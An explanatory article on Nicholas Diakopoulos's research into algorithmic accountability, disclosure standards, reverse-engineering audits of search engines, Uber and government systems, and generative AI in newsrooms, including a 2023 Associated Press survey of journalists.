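# Nicholas Diakopoulos on algorithmic accountability and the regulation of generative AI

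## What does Diakopoulos mean by algorithmic accountability, and what does he want disclosed?

Nicholas Diakopoulos is a computer scientist at Northwestern University who works in computational journalism, the use and study of algorithms and data for finding, producing and distributing news. Much of his work is about algorithmic accountability, the obligation of the people behind an algorithm to report, explain or justify its decisions and to mitigate its harms. He has proposed what they should disclose and described how reporters can investigate an algorithm when its operators disclose nothing. Since 2023 he has also written about generative AI (which produces text, images, audio or video on request) in newsrooms and under European law.

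According to a 2019 Georgia Tech profile, Diakopoulos is the son of a newspaper and magazine editor, earned his doctorate in computer science at Georgia Tech and co-founded a programme in computational journalism there. The European Journalism Observatory lists research posts at Columbia, Rutgers and the City University of New York before he became an assistant professor at the University of Maryland's journalism college. At Columbia he was a fellow of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which published his report on investigating algorithms. The Northwestern School of Communication's *Nicholas Diakopoulos* page now lists him as professor of communication studies and, by courtesy, of computer science. He directs the university's Computational Journalism Lab and is director of graduate studies for a doctoral programme in technology and social behaviour.

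### Four kinds of decision

In *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, Diakopoulos (2013) used a change to Google's search ranking to show that a private ranking rule can work much as a law does, sometimes for the better. In 2013 Google pushed down websites that published arrest photographs and, in some cases, charged people to remove them. Oregon, Georgia and Utah had passed laws against part of the same business. Diakopoulos objected that citizens can read a law but usually cannot read a ranking rule. To make such power easier to examine, he divided what algorithms do into four basic decisions: prioritising, classifying, associating and filtering.

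New York City's fire inspections are an example of prioritising. An algorithm ranked buildings by the likelihood of serious violations, and inspectors visited the highest-ranked first. With the algorithm, 70 per cent of inspections led to eviction orders from unsafe dwellings, compared with 13 per cent without it. Diakopoulos's example of classifying is YouTube's Content ID, which scans every uploaded video for copyrighted music and marks some as infringing. Association draws links between things or people. IBM sold social service agencies a product that does this. In a scenario from IBM's promotional paper, the software connects a would-be foster parent to his brother, a convicted felon, through a shared address and telephone number. The scenario ends with the conclusion that approving the man "is not recommended". The link is accurate, but it may not be a fair reason to reject him, and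 by then the social worker has already seen it. Filtering includes some information and excludes the rest. The Chinese platform Weibo, for example, scans posts before publication and passes the doubtful ones to a human censor.

Operators often chain these decisions together. Content ID classifies a video as infringing and may then remove it, which is filtering. It can mark a lawful video as infringing (a false positive) or miss an infringing one (a false negative). Engineers can tune a classifier to make fewer errors of one kind, but this usually causes more of the other.

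A made-up example shows why Diakopoulos calls the tuning a value judgement. Suppose users upload 1,000 videos containing copyrighted music, of which 100 infringe and 900 are fair use, copying that the law allows. A strict setting catches 95 of the infringing videos and wrongly removes 90 lawful ones. A lenient setting wrongly removes only 9 but misses 30 infringing ones. Anyone who counts all errors alike will prefer the lenient setting, which makes 39 errors rather than 95. A record company that thinks a missed infringement is ten times as bad as a wrongful removal will prefer the strict one, since its weighted total is 140 (90 + 10 × 5) against 309 (9 + 10 × 30). Which weighting is right cannot be settled from the data, so somebody at the company running the filter has to choose, and the choice favours either the record labels or the people who upload videos.

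Such errors can leave people unable to earn a living. In his 2016 article *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals, Diakopoulos mentioned a Boston man whose driving licence had been wrongly classified as fraudulent and who could not work until he had cleared up the mistake.

### Who has to answer

Diakopoulos calls autonomous decision-making the crux of algorithmic power, yet he holds people responsible for it. People choose the criteria for ranking, gather the data and define what counts as similar. They remain responsible when software derives its rules from examples, as in machine learning, because people often label the examples and the system can absorb their prejudices along with their knowledge. Leaving the final decision to a human operator doesn't help much, because by then the software has directed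 that person's attention to some cases and away from others.

He and twelve co-authors turned this view into a set of principles for FAT/ML, a research community concerned with fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Diakopoulos, Friedler, Arenas and colleagues, in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, reject "The algorithm did it" as an excuse and hold that a human is always ultimately responsible. They set out five principles:

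- Responsibility: give people harmed by the system a visible route to redress, and put a particular person in charge of timely remedies.
- Explainability: be able to explain decisions, and the data behind them, in non-technical terms to the people they affect.
- Accuracy: identify and log sources of error and uncertainty, so that the operator can plan for the worst case as well as the expected one.
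- Auditability: let outsiders probe the system, through documentation, technical access and terms of use that permit it.
- Fairness: ensure that decisions do not have discriminatory or unjust effects across groups such as races and sexes.

Developers would show how they meet these principles in a social impact statement. They would write it at the design stage, revise it before and after launch, and publish it when the system goes live. It would say who is responsible if the product harms users, what the realistic worst case is, and which groups stand to lose. Suggested steps include checking a random sample of the data by hand and publishing the error rate, calculating false positives and false negatives separately for different groups, and planning how to retire the system safely.

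All of this is voluntary, and the co-authors deliberately defined some terms loosely so that the principles would apply widely. A company therefore has much room to decide what "unjust" means in its own case. The OECD lists the document in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, without endorsing it. The entry shows no use cases, but that is weak evidence about uptake, since a company could follow the principles without telling the OECD.

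### What operators should disclose

In the Tow Center report Diakopoulos thought it might be too early for a disclosure standard, and offered a provisional list of things that operators might make public. In spring 2015 he led the organisation of a workshop at the Tow Center to take the matter further. About 50 people from the news media and universities discussed automatically written news, the use of simulation and prediction in stories, and algorithmic curation, and they brainstormed what an operator could reveal about each. Diakopoulos grouped the results in the 2016 article under five headings:

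- Human involvement: the purpose of the algorithm, who designed it, who controls it and who oversees it.
- Data: how accurate, complete, current and representative the data are, how people or software collected and edited them, and what personal information the system uses.
- Model: which variables go in, what weight each carries, and what assumptions the designers made.
- Inferencing, meaning the classifications or predictions that come out: the accuracy rate, the margin of error, the balance of false positives and false negatives, and what the operator does about known errors.
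- Algorithmic presence: whether an algorithm is at work at all, whether the operator is experimenting on users, and what the system has filtered from view.

Diakopoulos leaves source code off the list and considers publishing it in full "overkill in many if not most cases". He compares the disclosure he wants to crash-test results, which carmakers publish without explaining how they engineered the car, and to restaurant inspection scores, which cities publish without the recipes. Drivers and diners need to know how the car or restaurant performs. Code can also be useless to the person who gets it. He points out that government systems may run on programs more than 30 years old, which nobody could operate without equally old hardware.

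The comparison fits some headings better than others. Error rates resemble a crash-test result, but a list of the model's variables and their weights is much closer to the recipe, as a company could reasonably argue.

With Michael Koliska, Diakopoulos also analysed the discussions as a focus-group study, published in 2017. Moderators guided the participants through the three cases, and the participants collected and sorted possible disclosures. In the Columbia Journalism Review, Diakopoulos summarised the outcome as four layers: the data, the model, the inferences and the interface, where readers see the disclosure. Human involvement is no longer a separate category. The study found people so entangled with the algorithms that Diakopoulos treats their part as essential context for any disclosure. The participants saw many things that newsrooms could reveal, but also two obstacles: news organisations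 have little incentive to reveal them, and the detail may overwhelm readers. A focus group of this kind can establish what informed people think it possible to disclose, but not whether readers would use the information or whether publishing it would change how newsrooms behave.

Diakopoulos doubts that incentives will lead organisations to disclose information that would embarrass them. He writes that he is "enough of a pragmatist not to expect voluntary compliance", because organisations use disclosure to manage their image. He would look instead to regulation that compels disclosure, or at least to routine audits of important systems such as credit scoring. His slides for a journalists' conference (Diakopoulos, 2014) had already listed regulation as a method of accountability, along with internal transparency, public education and reverse engineering (working out how a system behaves from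 its inputs and outputs).

Diakopoulos acknowledges that mandatory disclosure can also fail. A 2007 law requires US federal agencies to report on their data mining. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported none for 2012, but the documents Edward Snowden leaked indicated that the National Security Agency was mining data.

### A right to test government algorithms

Diakopoulos asks more of governments than of companies because he believes a democratic government is legitimate only to the extent that it answers to its citizens. American citizens can already request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, and this has sometimes led to the disclosure of information about algorithms. In 1992, a court made the Federal Highway Administration disclose how it weighted the factors in its safety ratings of carriers. But agencies can withhold a supplier's trade secrets,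 and they do not have to create new records to answer a request. For example, if a program infers a person's race and uses it in a decision without storing it, there is no record of the inference to request.

His remedy is a Freedom of Information Processing Act. Members of the public could submit their own dataset to a government agency, which would have to run it through its algorithm and return the results. The agency would not have to disclose its code or formulas.

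A hypothetical agency scores housing benefit applications for fraud risk and investigates everyone who scores above 50. A reporter submits two records, each describing a 34-year-old with two children, an income of $1,900 a month, the same ZIP code and no earlier claims. The record that gives the applicant's race as Black scores 58, and the one that gives it as white scores 44. Since the records differ only in race, race has added 14 points, enough to trigger an investigation. The reporter would want to repeat the test with many such pairs, in case the system has some randomness in it, but would not need to see the code.

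Equal scores would prove much less, because the software might ignore the race field and still penalise ZIP codes where mostly Black families live. The reporter's two records would not reveal this. Paul de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, describes this as the proxy problem, in which a variable can be useful for prediction and also stand in for race or sex. To detect a proxy, the reporter would need a large set of past cases with known outcomes, and would compare how often the system wrongly flags honest applicants in each group. The proposed act would allow this test, because the public picks the test data, but it would not supply the known outcomes, which only the agency may have.

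### Whether disclosure leads to accountability

De Laat considers total transparency towards the public but rejects most of it. He argues that publishing datasets would leak private information, publishing models would encourage people to game them, and companies would lose their edge over competitors. Many machine-learning models are also too complex for even experts to interpret. He concludes that full transparency should normally be limited to oversight bodies, although people affected by a decision should get an explanation of it. He does not think outside audits make up for the public's limited access, because they take a lot of labour and yield limited information.

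Diakopoulos never asked for total transparency. He answers the trade secrets objection by saying that benchmarks and aggregate results reveal little, and in the Tow Center report he suggested showing some factors only to an outside auditor who would keep them confidential. This is close to de Laat's position, but the two differ over how much the rest of the public should learn about the model.

This makes gaming the harder dispute. Diakopoulos argues that people cannot game a criterion that does not depend on their behaviour, and that some gaming would be welcome. If credit agencies published their criteria, for example, people would improve their scores by managing their money responsibly. For the remaining cases, he recommends working out in advance who could exploit a disclosure and designing systems that are harder to manipulate. De Laat agrees about simple rankings, since a hotel that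 knows guests rate cleanliness will clean its rooms. But he thinks predictive models are different because they often rely on factors that are only correlated with what they predict. If lenders mark applicants down for using credit cards, an applicant can cancel the cards without becoming any more likely to repay. Diakopoulos's credit example therefore works only for criteria that are themselves part of being a good borrower, and a real scoring model probably uses both kinds. De Laat's argument is stronger, at least for models that rely on such correlations.

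To deal with complexity, Diakopoulos proposes plain-language disclosure at several levels of detail, with journalists interpreting it much as business reporters interpret company accounts. He also favours letting people experiment, and with the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* he built an app that ranked programming languages using 12 weighted inputs, which readers could reweight. Of 1,285 tweets sharing the app, about one in six indicated that someone had done so. He did not claim much for this result, and people who tweet about programming languages are not representative of the general public. For models that nobody can read, Diakopoulos and de Laat both point to research on methods that produce short lists of human-readable rules. De Laat would accept some loss of accuracy to get them. Testing inputs against outputs also works on an unreadable model, but it shows what the model does without explaining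 why.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, object to the ideal of transparency itself, and count Diakopoulos's 2016 article among the proposals that rest on it. They list ten limitations. One is that people can see inside a system without understanding it. Google's engineers had complete access to the photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and still could not say precisely where the problem arose. Another is that systems change, so a disclosure describes a system only at one moment. Exposure also does little to an organisation that can tolerate it, as data brokers have. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine the people and institutions connected with the code than look inside the system.

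Much of this counts against publishing source code, which Diakopoulos does not want either. His test datasets involve working with a system rather than looking inside it, he calls for continual reassessment because algorithms keep learning, and he puts human involvement first among his headings. The argument about power is more damaging, because an operator can publish a high error rate and carry on if nobody can make it stop. In 2016, danah boyd made a similar complaint in Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope" and obscures the politics at stake.

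Diakopoulos's chapter "Transparency" in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020) seems to give disclosure a more limited role, judging by how other scholars cite it. Larsson et al. (2022), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, cite it when describing transparency as a mechanism that promotes accountability. Cooper et al. (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, cite it for the claim that people need transparency to find the source of a harm and possible ways to reduce it. They also cite him for the point that professional standards alone do not guarantee accountability.

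Cooper and colleagues then take up a definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens. He considers someone accountable when they must explain themselves to a forum, such as a court or an oversight committee, that can question them, pass judgement and possibly impose sanctions. Diakopoulos's five headings detail what to explain but mostly leave open which forum should hear it. Diakopoulos (2025) has since addressed the role of forums, describing AI accountability as "a joint effort". His example is SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, which legal, social, political and media forums together held to account.

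## How can a journalist investigate an algorithm from outside, and what has this found?

When an operator discloses nothing, a reporter can still give the system inputs and record the outputs. Diakopoulos calls such work algorithmic accountability reporting, which investigates how an algorithm exercises power, where it errs and whom it disadvantages. In the Tow Center report, Diakopoulos described a method for this reporting based on reverse engineering. The reporter chooses an algorithm that matters, samples its inputs and outputs, and looks for a story in the results. The data cannot show why people built the system that way, so the reporter then has to find out through interviews and documents.

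### From target to story

A good algorithm to investigate affects many people and appears to have made a bad decision. To recognise a bad decision, the reporter needs an idea of how the algorithm should behave, which can come from the law, social norms, the company's own statements or a rival product.

The next step depends on what the reporter can observe. Sometimes the reporter can see both the inputs and the outputs. The Wall Street Journal, for example, compared the prices that shopping websites showed to computers that appeared to be in different places and to have different browsing histories. At Staples, an office supplies chain, the distance to a rival's store explained about 90 per cent of the pricing pattern.

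More often, a journalist can see only the outputs. New York City's education department scored teachers on how much they had supposedly contributed to their pupils' results, and news organisations obtained the scores, but not the inputs, through a records request. Journalists could tell from the scores alone that they were very noisy, because the correlation between the same teacher's scores for different pupils or classes was only 24 per cent, but they could not tell where the noise came from.

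Diakopoulos prefers experiments where they are possible, because the reporter can change one input and see whether the output changes. With data somebody else collected, many things vary together, and the reporter has to guess which the algorithm uses.

### The autocomplete audit

His own main example is a 2013 audit of the suggestions that Google and Bing offer as a user types. Google had said publicly that it excluded suggestions related to pornography, violence, hate speech and copyright infringement, and Bing had said that it detected adult or offensive content. Diakopoulos used these statements to decide what to test. He compiled 110 sex-related words from academic linguists and from Urban Dictionary, a website of user-written slang definitions. He sent each word to the companies' application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program query another, and treated a word as blocked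 if it returned no suggestions. He also tested the words with "child" in front.

The search engines blocked many of the most obvious words but missed others, and with the prefix added, some suggestions led to child pornography. These suggestions broke the companies' stated policy and pointed users towards illegal material, so Diakopoulos had a story without knowing how either filter worked. The evidence that the companies blocked particular words is weaker, because a word that few people search for might also return no suggestions.

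To study violence, Diakopoulos queried Google with 348 words from a Random House list of violent actions, which produced 14,000 results. He kept only those that also mentioned a man, woman, other person or animal, which left fewer than 1,000 to read. This filter would also have discarded a dangerous suggestion that named no victim, such as one about making a weapon.

An API's results can differ from what users see. Google's API returned 20 suggestions, while its search page displayed four or ten depending on the user's settings. Bing's API returned 12, and its page displayed eight. Diakopoulos did not report suggestions that users would never have seen. Michael Keller of The Daily Beast had more trouble when he investigated which misspelt words, including "abortion" and "rape", the iPhone would not correct. The phone itself corrected some words that its API did not. Keller eventually ran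 simulated iPhones on several computers, with a script that typed each word and clicked on it as a person would.

### Uber in Washington

In early 2015 Diakopoulos investigated surge pricing, Uber's practice of raising fares where demand exceeds supply. Uber said higher fares encouraged more drivers to go online. Diakopoulos analysed a month of prices in Washington, D.C., and concluded that surges mainly moved drivers who were already working, as he recounts in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*. Neighbourhoods without a surge would then have fewer cars and longer waits.

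A separate team found that many drivers left surge areas because they expected fewer customers there, according to ProPublica's *Uber Surge Pricing May Not Lead to a Surge in Drivers*. Uber replied that its own analysis had shown surges attracting drivers, and that the study rested on "extremely limited, public data". Both outside studies cast doubt on Uber's account, but they disagree about which way drivers move. Outsiders do not have the Uber records that could probably settle the question.

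Diakopoulos and Jennifer Stark, a member of his lab, followed up in 2016 by asking which neighbourhoods got worse service. They laid a grid of points over the city, removed those in rivers and parks, and added others until every census tract had at least one. This gave them 276 locations. Their program recorded the expected wait and the surge multiplier at each location every three minutes for four weeks, from 3 February to 2 March. They analysed uberX and found that waits were longer in tracts with more people of colour, even after controlling for income, poverty and population density.

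Stark recalls in OpenNews' *How I Investigated Uber Surge Pricing in D.C.* that the idea to control for density came from an Uber engineer, who asked about it when she and Diakopoulos called the company for comment. Diakopoulos kept the call going while Stark re-ran the model with that control, and the finding held.

Stark and Diakopoulos could not separate supply from demand, because the API gave them no count of riders or drivers. Drivers might have been avoiding some neighbourhoods, or few people there might have been opening the app, which would have made surges rare and given drivers little reason to come. Stark pointed out that nearly 15 per cent of Washington's residents had no bank account, which makes Uber hard to use.

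The pair published their code and data, which let outsiders check the work more closely than most newspaper investigations allow, and a reader found a bug in the collection script. They fixed it in October 2016 and gathered new data. In Stark and Diakopoulos (2016), *Correction to "Uber seems to offer better service in areas with more white people"*, the share of time that tracts spent surging fell from 16–47 per cent to 2–32 per cent, and waits in the best-served mostly white tracts fell from just over four minutes to just over three. The racial difference remained and was statistically stronger, which they took as a sign that the bug had only added noise. But they had also switched to a different kind of regression, so the new data may not fully explain the stronger result.

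### Google and elections

Diakopoulos's first audit of election searches was less well received. According to a University of Maryland article, in December 2015 he, Daniel Trielli and Sean Mussenden collected the first page of Google results for 16 presidential candidates on several days and had crowdsourced raters judge them. The blogger Patrick Durusau reported that Democrats averaged 7 favourable results out of 10 and Republicans 5.9. When he tried some of the searches himself, he saw mostly campaign pages, Twitter accounts and Wikipedia articles. Techdirt's *No, Google Isn't 'Pushing' People To Vote For Bernie Sanders* (2015) called the analysis wrong "in the most un-scientific way possible".

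The figures do not show that Google favoured anyone. Only three well-known Democrats were still running, so their average depended on very few people. More importantly, the count had no baseline. If the web held more favourable pages about Democrats, a neutral search engine would also have returned more of them.

A later audit, *Search as News Curator* (Trielli and Diakopoulos, 2019), included a baseline. It studied Top Stories, a box of news articles on Google's results page. Between 30 October and 30 November 2017, Trielli and Diakopoulos tracked 188 queries about current news, running each once a minute for 24 hours from a browser with no search history. Of the 678 news sources that appeared, 20 received more than half of all impressions (appearances of a link). CNN, The New York Times and The Washington Post together received 23 per cent. For "Rex Tillerson", then the US secretary of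 state, the box showed links from 38 sources, but two of them received three-quarters of the impressions.

The researchers measured political leaning with existing ratings based on the politics of the Facebook users who shared each outlet's articles. Left-leaning outlets received 62.4 per cent of impressions and right-leaning ones 11.3 per cent, while the rest went to unrated outlets. They also looked up the same queries in GDELT, a database that monitors news around the world. It held 2.2 articles from left-leaning outlets for every one from a right-leaning outlet, compared with 3.2 in Top Stories. Most of the imbalance therefore already existed in the available news, and Google's selection increased it somewhat.

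Even the increase is uncertain, because 84 per cent of the GDELT articles came from unrated outlets, compared with 32 per cent of those in Top Stories. A real increase would still not prove a political preference, because an algorithm that favoured large national outlets could produce the same pattern if liberals happened to share those outlets more. After Diakopoulos described the audit in the Columbia Journalism Review, The Daily Wire's *CONFIRMED* presented it as proof that Google favours left-wing websites.

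The next audit examined whether voters who choose different search terms get different results. For *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections* (2020), Trielli and Diakopoulos asked people of differing politics in California, Ohio and Texas what they would type to learn about Senate candidates, then ran those searches. The terms differed between groups, but Google returned many of the same results for each group. A Stanford team also audited searches for 2018 candidates and found mostly centrist sources and no overall bias towards either party, Stanford News reported.

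For *Algorithmic Agenda Setting* (2022), Trielli and Diakopoulos ran hourly searches during the 2020 presidential election campaign, from 3 September to 3 November. They searched for "Joe Biden" and "Donald Trump", alone and with each of 22 topics that Americans had named in a Gallup poll as the country's most important problems. Of the 20 websites that appeared most often in the results, 16 were news media. The other four were Biden's campaign site, the White House, Wikipedia and the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Nineteen sites supplied half of all the links.

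This time they also examined what the pages were about, using software to label the topics and comparing them with those in some 27,000 news articles. Topics ranked in a similar order in Google's results and in the news (a correlation of about 0.7 for each candidate), but their shares of the coverage differed. Users could change the mix of topics only to a limited extent by changing their searches. Immigration was absent from the results for the candidates' names alone and rose to just 5.8 per cent for Biden and 6.8 per cent for Trump when the search included it.

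These audits sent their queries from a server in Ohio, without the history a real user accumulates. This made the searches comparable but didn't show what any particular voter saw. AlgorithmWatch, a German research organisation, instead collected results from real users for its country's 2017 election. More than 4,000 volunteers, who may not have been typical users, installed a browser plug-in and donated almost six million search results.

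### Finding government algorithms

A reporter cannot test an algorithm without knowing it exists. In 2018 The Verge revealed that New Orleans police had worked for six years with Palantir, a data analysis company, on software to identify likely offenders and victims of violence. Key city council members had not known about the work. About two weeks later the mayor's office said it would not renew the contract.

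Diakopoulos and colleagues built Algorithm Tips, a website that offers reporters methods, examples and a database of government algorithms that might deserve investigation. The database first covered the US federal government and later other jurisdictions. Diakopoulos was helping to maintain the site in 2018, according to Nieman Lab's *Holding algorithms (and the people behind them) accountable is still tricky* (2018). An entry in the database is only a lead, and the records needed to pursue it may be hard to get. The law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 requests about six predictive programs to agencies in 23 states. Only six agencies supplied any material about the algorithms.

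When journalists do obtain records, these can be enough to investigate an algorithm. The journalist Rob Arthur obtained 400,000 arrest records and matching scores from a Chicago police algorithm that rated people's risk of involvement in violence. He fitted a simple linear model that accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the scores, although the city had said it was withholding some of the variables. Diakopoulos said the close fit gave the journalists more confidence to publish.

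In *The Algorithms Beat*, a later chapter for data journalists, Diakopoulos sorts stories like these into four types: discrimination, mistakes, breaches of legal or social norms, and misuse by people. An example of a mistake is YouTube Kids letting violent videos through to children, and an example of a breach is Facebook's friend suggestions revealing a sex worker's real identity to her clients.

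ProPublica's 2016 investigation of risk scores for criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, illustrates both discrimination and misuse. Its reporters compared the scores with arrests over the following two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labelled high risk. The county had also scored women with a version of the tool designed for men.

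The company behind the scores replied that they were equally accurate for both races. Both sides could be right. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 white defendants are later rearrested. The tool flags 60 of the Black defendants, 40 of them correctly, and 15 of the white defendants, 10 of them correctly. Two-thirds of the flags are correct in each group. Yet the tool has wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 Black defendants who were not rearrested (40 per cent), and only 5 of the 80 white ones (6 per cent). Since the data support both claims, the reporter has to decide which comparison matters and defend the choice.

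### How the inference fails

Diakopoulos uses ProPublica's Message Machine as an example of a wrong inference. During the 2012 presidential campaign, Barack Obama's team sent people different versions of the same email. ProPublica collected thousands of these emails from recipients, who filled in a survey about themselves. It used the survey answers in place of the campaign's data, which it could not see. In one case it reported that the campaign was targeting people by age. After the election, the journalists learned that the campaign had actually used donation history, which was correlated with age.

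A reporter can mistake targeting by donation history for targeting by age. Suppose a campaign sends one version of an email to everyone who has donated before, and 80 per cent of older recipients have donated but only 20 per cent of younger ones. Older recipients will be four times as likely to receive that version, even though the campaign never looks at age. Comparing older and younger donors would reveal the error, since they all receive the same version. But a reporter can only make that comparison for variables that the survey covers accurately.

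Uber presented a similar difficulty. In *The Algorithms Beat*, Diakopoulos accepts that the longer waits cannot be attributed to the pricing algorithm, because drivers' behaviour and biases also affect the service. He advises reporters to concentrate on outcomes and leave the mechanism to later investigation. This is sensible, but it means that an audit will often show a disparity without showing who should fix it. Reporters also cannot infer intent from a pattern. Scott Klein, an editor at ProPublica, considered using software to detect gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts for party advantage, but gave up the idea because gerrymandering "is a motive, not a shape".

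Systems also change while reporters are testing them. *The Algorithms Beat* reports that Google changes its search algorithm 500 to 600 times a year, and shopping sites run experiments on customers that look like random noise to an outsider. Sending all the inputs at the same time reduces the problem within a single test, but only repeated audits can show whether a finding still holds.

In 2013 Diakopoulos warned American reporters that software licences often forbid reverse engineering, and that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act might be a greater legal danger. Andrew Auernheimer had received a 41-month prison sentence under the act after writing a script that collected customer data AT&T had left on a public website. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court read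 the act more narrowly, holding that people do not break it merely by misusing access they are entitled to. The court left open whether a written ban, such as a website's terms of use, can remove that entitlement. The criminal risk to a reporter who queries a public website is therefore probably lower than in 2013, but a company can still sue for breach of contract or block the reporter's account.

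### Chatbots

The method also works on chatbots, but it needs many more repetitions because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, while a search engine's results are fairly stable from one minute to the next. If a chatbot gets a question about voting wrong one time in ten, a reporter who asks once will probably see no error. A reporter who asks 20 times, in separate conversations, has an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰).

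Comparisons need even larger samples. Suppose a reporter sends a chatbot two requests that differ only in the user's apparent race, 100 times each, and it refuses 12 of one and 18 of the other. That gap could easily arise by chance, but the same rates over 2,000 attempts each would be strong evidence of a difference. Phrasing can also affect the answers, so the reporter would have to repeat the test with several versions of the request. Somebody also has to judge the free-text answers.

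Chatbots have the same gap between the API and what users see that troubled Diakopoulos and Keller in 2013. A tester who reaches a model through its API may not get the standing instructions, web search or safeguards that the company adds to its public app, so the API and the app can answer the same question differently. To report on what the public sees, testers need to sample the public product, as Keller eventually did with the iPhone. For questions about where to vote, they would have a clearer baseline than the election audits had, since a polling place has one correct address.

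## What does he think automation and generative AI do to journalism?

Diakopoulos also studies the algorithms that journalists themselves use. In *Automating the News*, Diakopoulos (2019) argues that software will take over parts of journalists' work but few whole jobs. A job mixes many kinds of task, and he expected algorithms to do more of the routine ones while people kept those that need judgement. He cited economists' estimates that the technology of the time could automate about 15 per cent of reporters' time and 9 per cent of editors', compared with 69 per cent for paralegals. He therefore expected journalism jobs as a whole to be stable, and thought most newsrooms would come to rely on hybrid work, in which people and algorithms each do part of a story.

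In *How Computation is Changing Journalism*, published in Communications of the ACM, he says his favourite example comes from the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The newspaper had 100,000 documents that might contain evidence of sexual misconduct by doctors. At three minutes each, reading them all would have taken one reporter 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years. Machine learning picked out the documents most likely to describe misconduct, and journalists read those. In 2016 the paper reported that more than 2,400 doctors across the United States had been disciplined for sexual misconduct, and that about half still had licences and were seeing patients.

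Automated writing also needs people. When the Associated Press began to automate its stories on company earnings in 2014, journalists wrote the templates and software filled in the figures. Somebody has to keep such templates and data feeds up to date, and Diakopoulos expects that combining human and automated work will create more jobs configuring, checking and supervising systems.

Kirkus Reviews wondered whether bosses might like machines that can replace human editors. This is a serious objection, because the economists estimated what software can do without predicting how owners will use it. If software saves 15 per cent of the time of 100 reporters, the owner can assign more stories or dismiss 15 reporters. An owner may also accept a worse story if it costs almost nothing. Diakopoulos did limit his forecast to "the current state-of-the-art", which has changed a great deal since 2019.

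### Editorial values in the tools

Diakopoulos believes people can shape how technology develops. He wants journalists to help design their tools, because a tool that ranks or selects material applies somebody's idea of what is newsworthy.

In 2010, Diakopoulos built Vox Civitas with Mor Naaman and Funda Kivran-Swaine to help journalists find useful tweets about televised events such as presidential speeches. It estimated how relevant each tweet was by comparing its words with what the speaker was saying at the time, and how unusual it was by comparing them with other tweets from the same minutes. Reporters could filter by either measure to look for typical or unusual reactions.

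CommentIQ, a later tool, helped moderators find good reader comments on news articles. It gave each comment separate scores for qualities such as relevance to the article, readability and personal experience, and moderators could decide how much each score counted. It estimated personal experience by counting words such as "I" and "family", a crude method but easy to understand.

Suppose a nurse's story about her own hospital scores 0.4 for relevance, 0.9 for personal experience and 0.6 for readability, and an argument about health policy scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7. With equal weights, the nurse's story ranks first, by 1.9 to 1.7. If the moderator doubles the weight on relevance, the policy argument ranks first, by 2.6 to 2.3. Neither order is more correct, since a newspaper that wants readers' experiences will choose different weights from one that wants debate. In CommentIQ, the moderator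 can see and change the weights.

Diakopoulos (2020), in *Computational News Discovery*, examined algorithms that direct journalists' attention to possible unreported stories. His database of government algorithms, Algorithm Tips, is one such tool. These tools can save reporters a lot of searching, but they may never learn about a lead that the software ranked low. In a talk reported by The Stanford Daily, Diakopoulos warned that algorithms can "divert attention in characteristic ways" and that journalists must be ready to fill the gaps. To do that, they would have to regularly check a sample of what the software left out.

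In a 2019 essay he argued that journalism scholars should also take up design, by helping to build newsroom technology and developing rigorous ways to measure whether it works. This was reasonable to ask of a field that mostly described other people's tools, and it became more pressing once any reporter could use a chatbot.

### What journalists told the Associated Press

For *Generative AI in Journalism* (2024), Diakopoulos, Cools, Li and colleagues surveyed 292 people in the news industry between 4 and 22 December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The Associated Press published the study and distributed the questionnaire through its email lists, social media and Slack groups. About 62 per cent of respondents worked in North America and 25 per cent in Europe. Editors were the largest group, and respondents had worked in the industry for an average of 18 years.

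Nearly three-quarters of respondents (73.8 per cent) said that they or their organisation had used generative AI. This figure probably overstates use across the industry at the time, because people interested in AI were more likely to respond, and respondents could answer yes if anyone in their organisation had used it. The researchers describe the sample as some of the "more savvy and seasoned" members of the profession.

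They asked what respondents had used generative AI for, and what they would like to use it for if the results were good enough:

| Task | Had used it (181 answers) | Wanted to use it (229 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Producing text | 69.6% | 78.6% |
| Gathering and making sense of information | 21.5% | 34.9% |
| Producing images, audio or video | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Business tasks | 16.6% | 27.5% |
| Translation | 8.8% | 8.7% |
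| Working with data | 7.7% | 14.4% |
| Transcription | 7.2% | 10.5% |

Text included headlines, social media posts, summaries and first drafts. The largest rise was in gathering information, for example by scanning local government and social media for news. Some of the rise may come from the wording, because the question about wishes asked for at least three tasks. But the wording cannot explain the whole pattern, because interest in translation did not rise and interest in data work almost doubled.

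The answers partly support the idea of hybrid work. Respondents each chose a task from their own job and said whether they wanted AI's help with it. Of the 20 who chose analysing data or information, 16 said yes and none said no. Of the 28 who chose a creative task, 9 said yes, 11 maybe and 8 no. They also rated processing information as more tedious than thinking creatively (3.1 against 1.6 on a scale of 1 to 4). These groups are small, and the answers reflect what journalists would like to hand over, which may differ from what their employers choose to automate.

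About half of respondents said generative AI had already changed their tasks or workflows. Some saved hours on image editing, while others spent so long writing prompts and correcting the output that they gained little. One organisation had stopped hiring freelancers for basic translation and copywriting. Freelancers can therefore lose work even if no staff jobs are cut, and a survey of people with jobs in the industry will tend to miss those who do.

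The most common ethical worry was a lack of human supervision, which 48 of 174 respondents mentioned. Inaccuracy came next with 36, then bias with 21. (The published percentages for these answers are lower than the counts imply, so the counts are a better guide.) Of the 34 people who proposed banning particular uses, 19 wanted to ban generating entire pieces of content. When asked how they dealt with ethical problems, one in five said they did not use generative AI, 15 per cent said they verified its output, and only 3.5 per cent mentioned testing the system itself.

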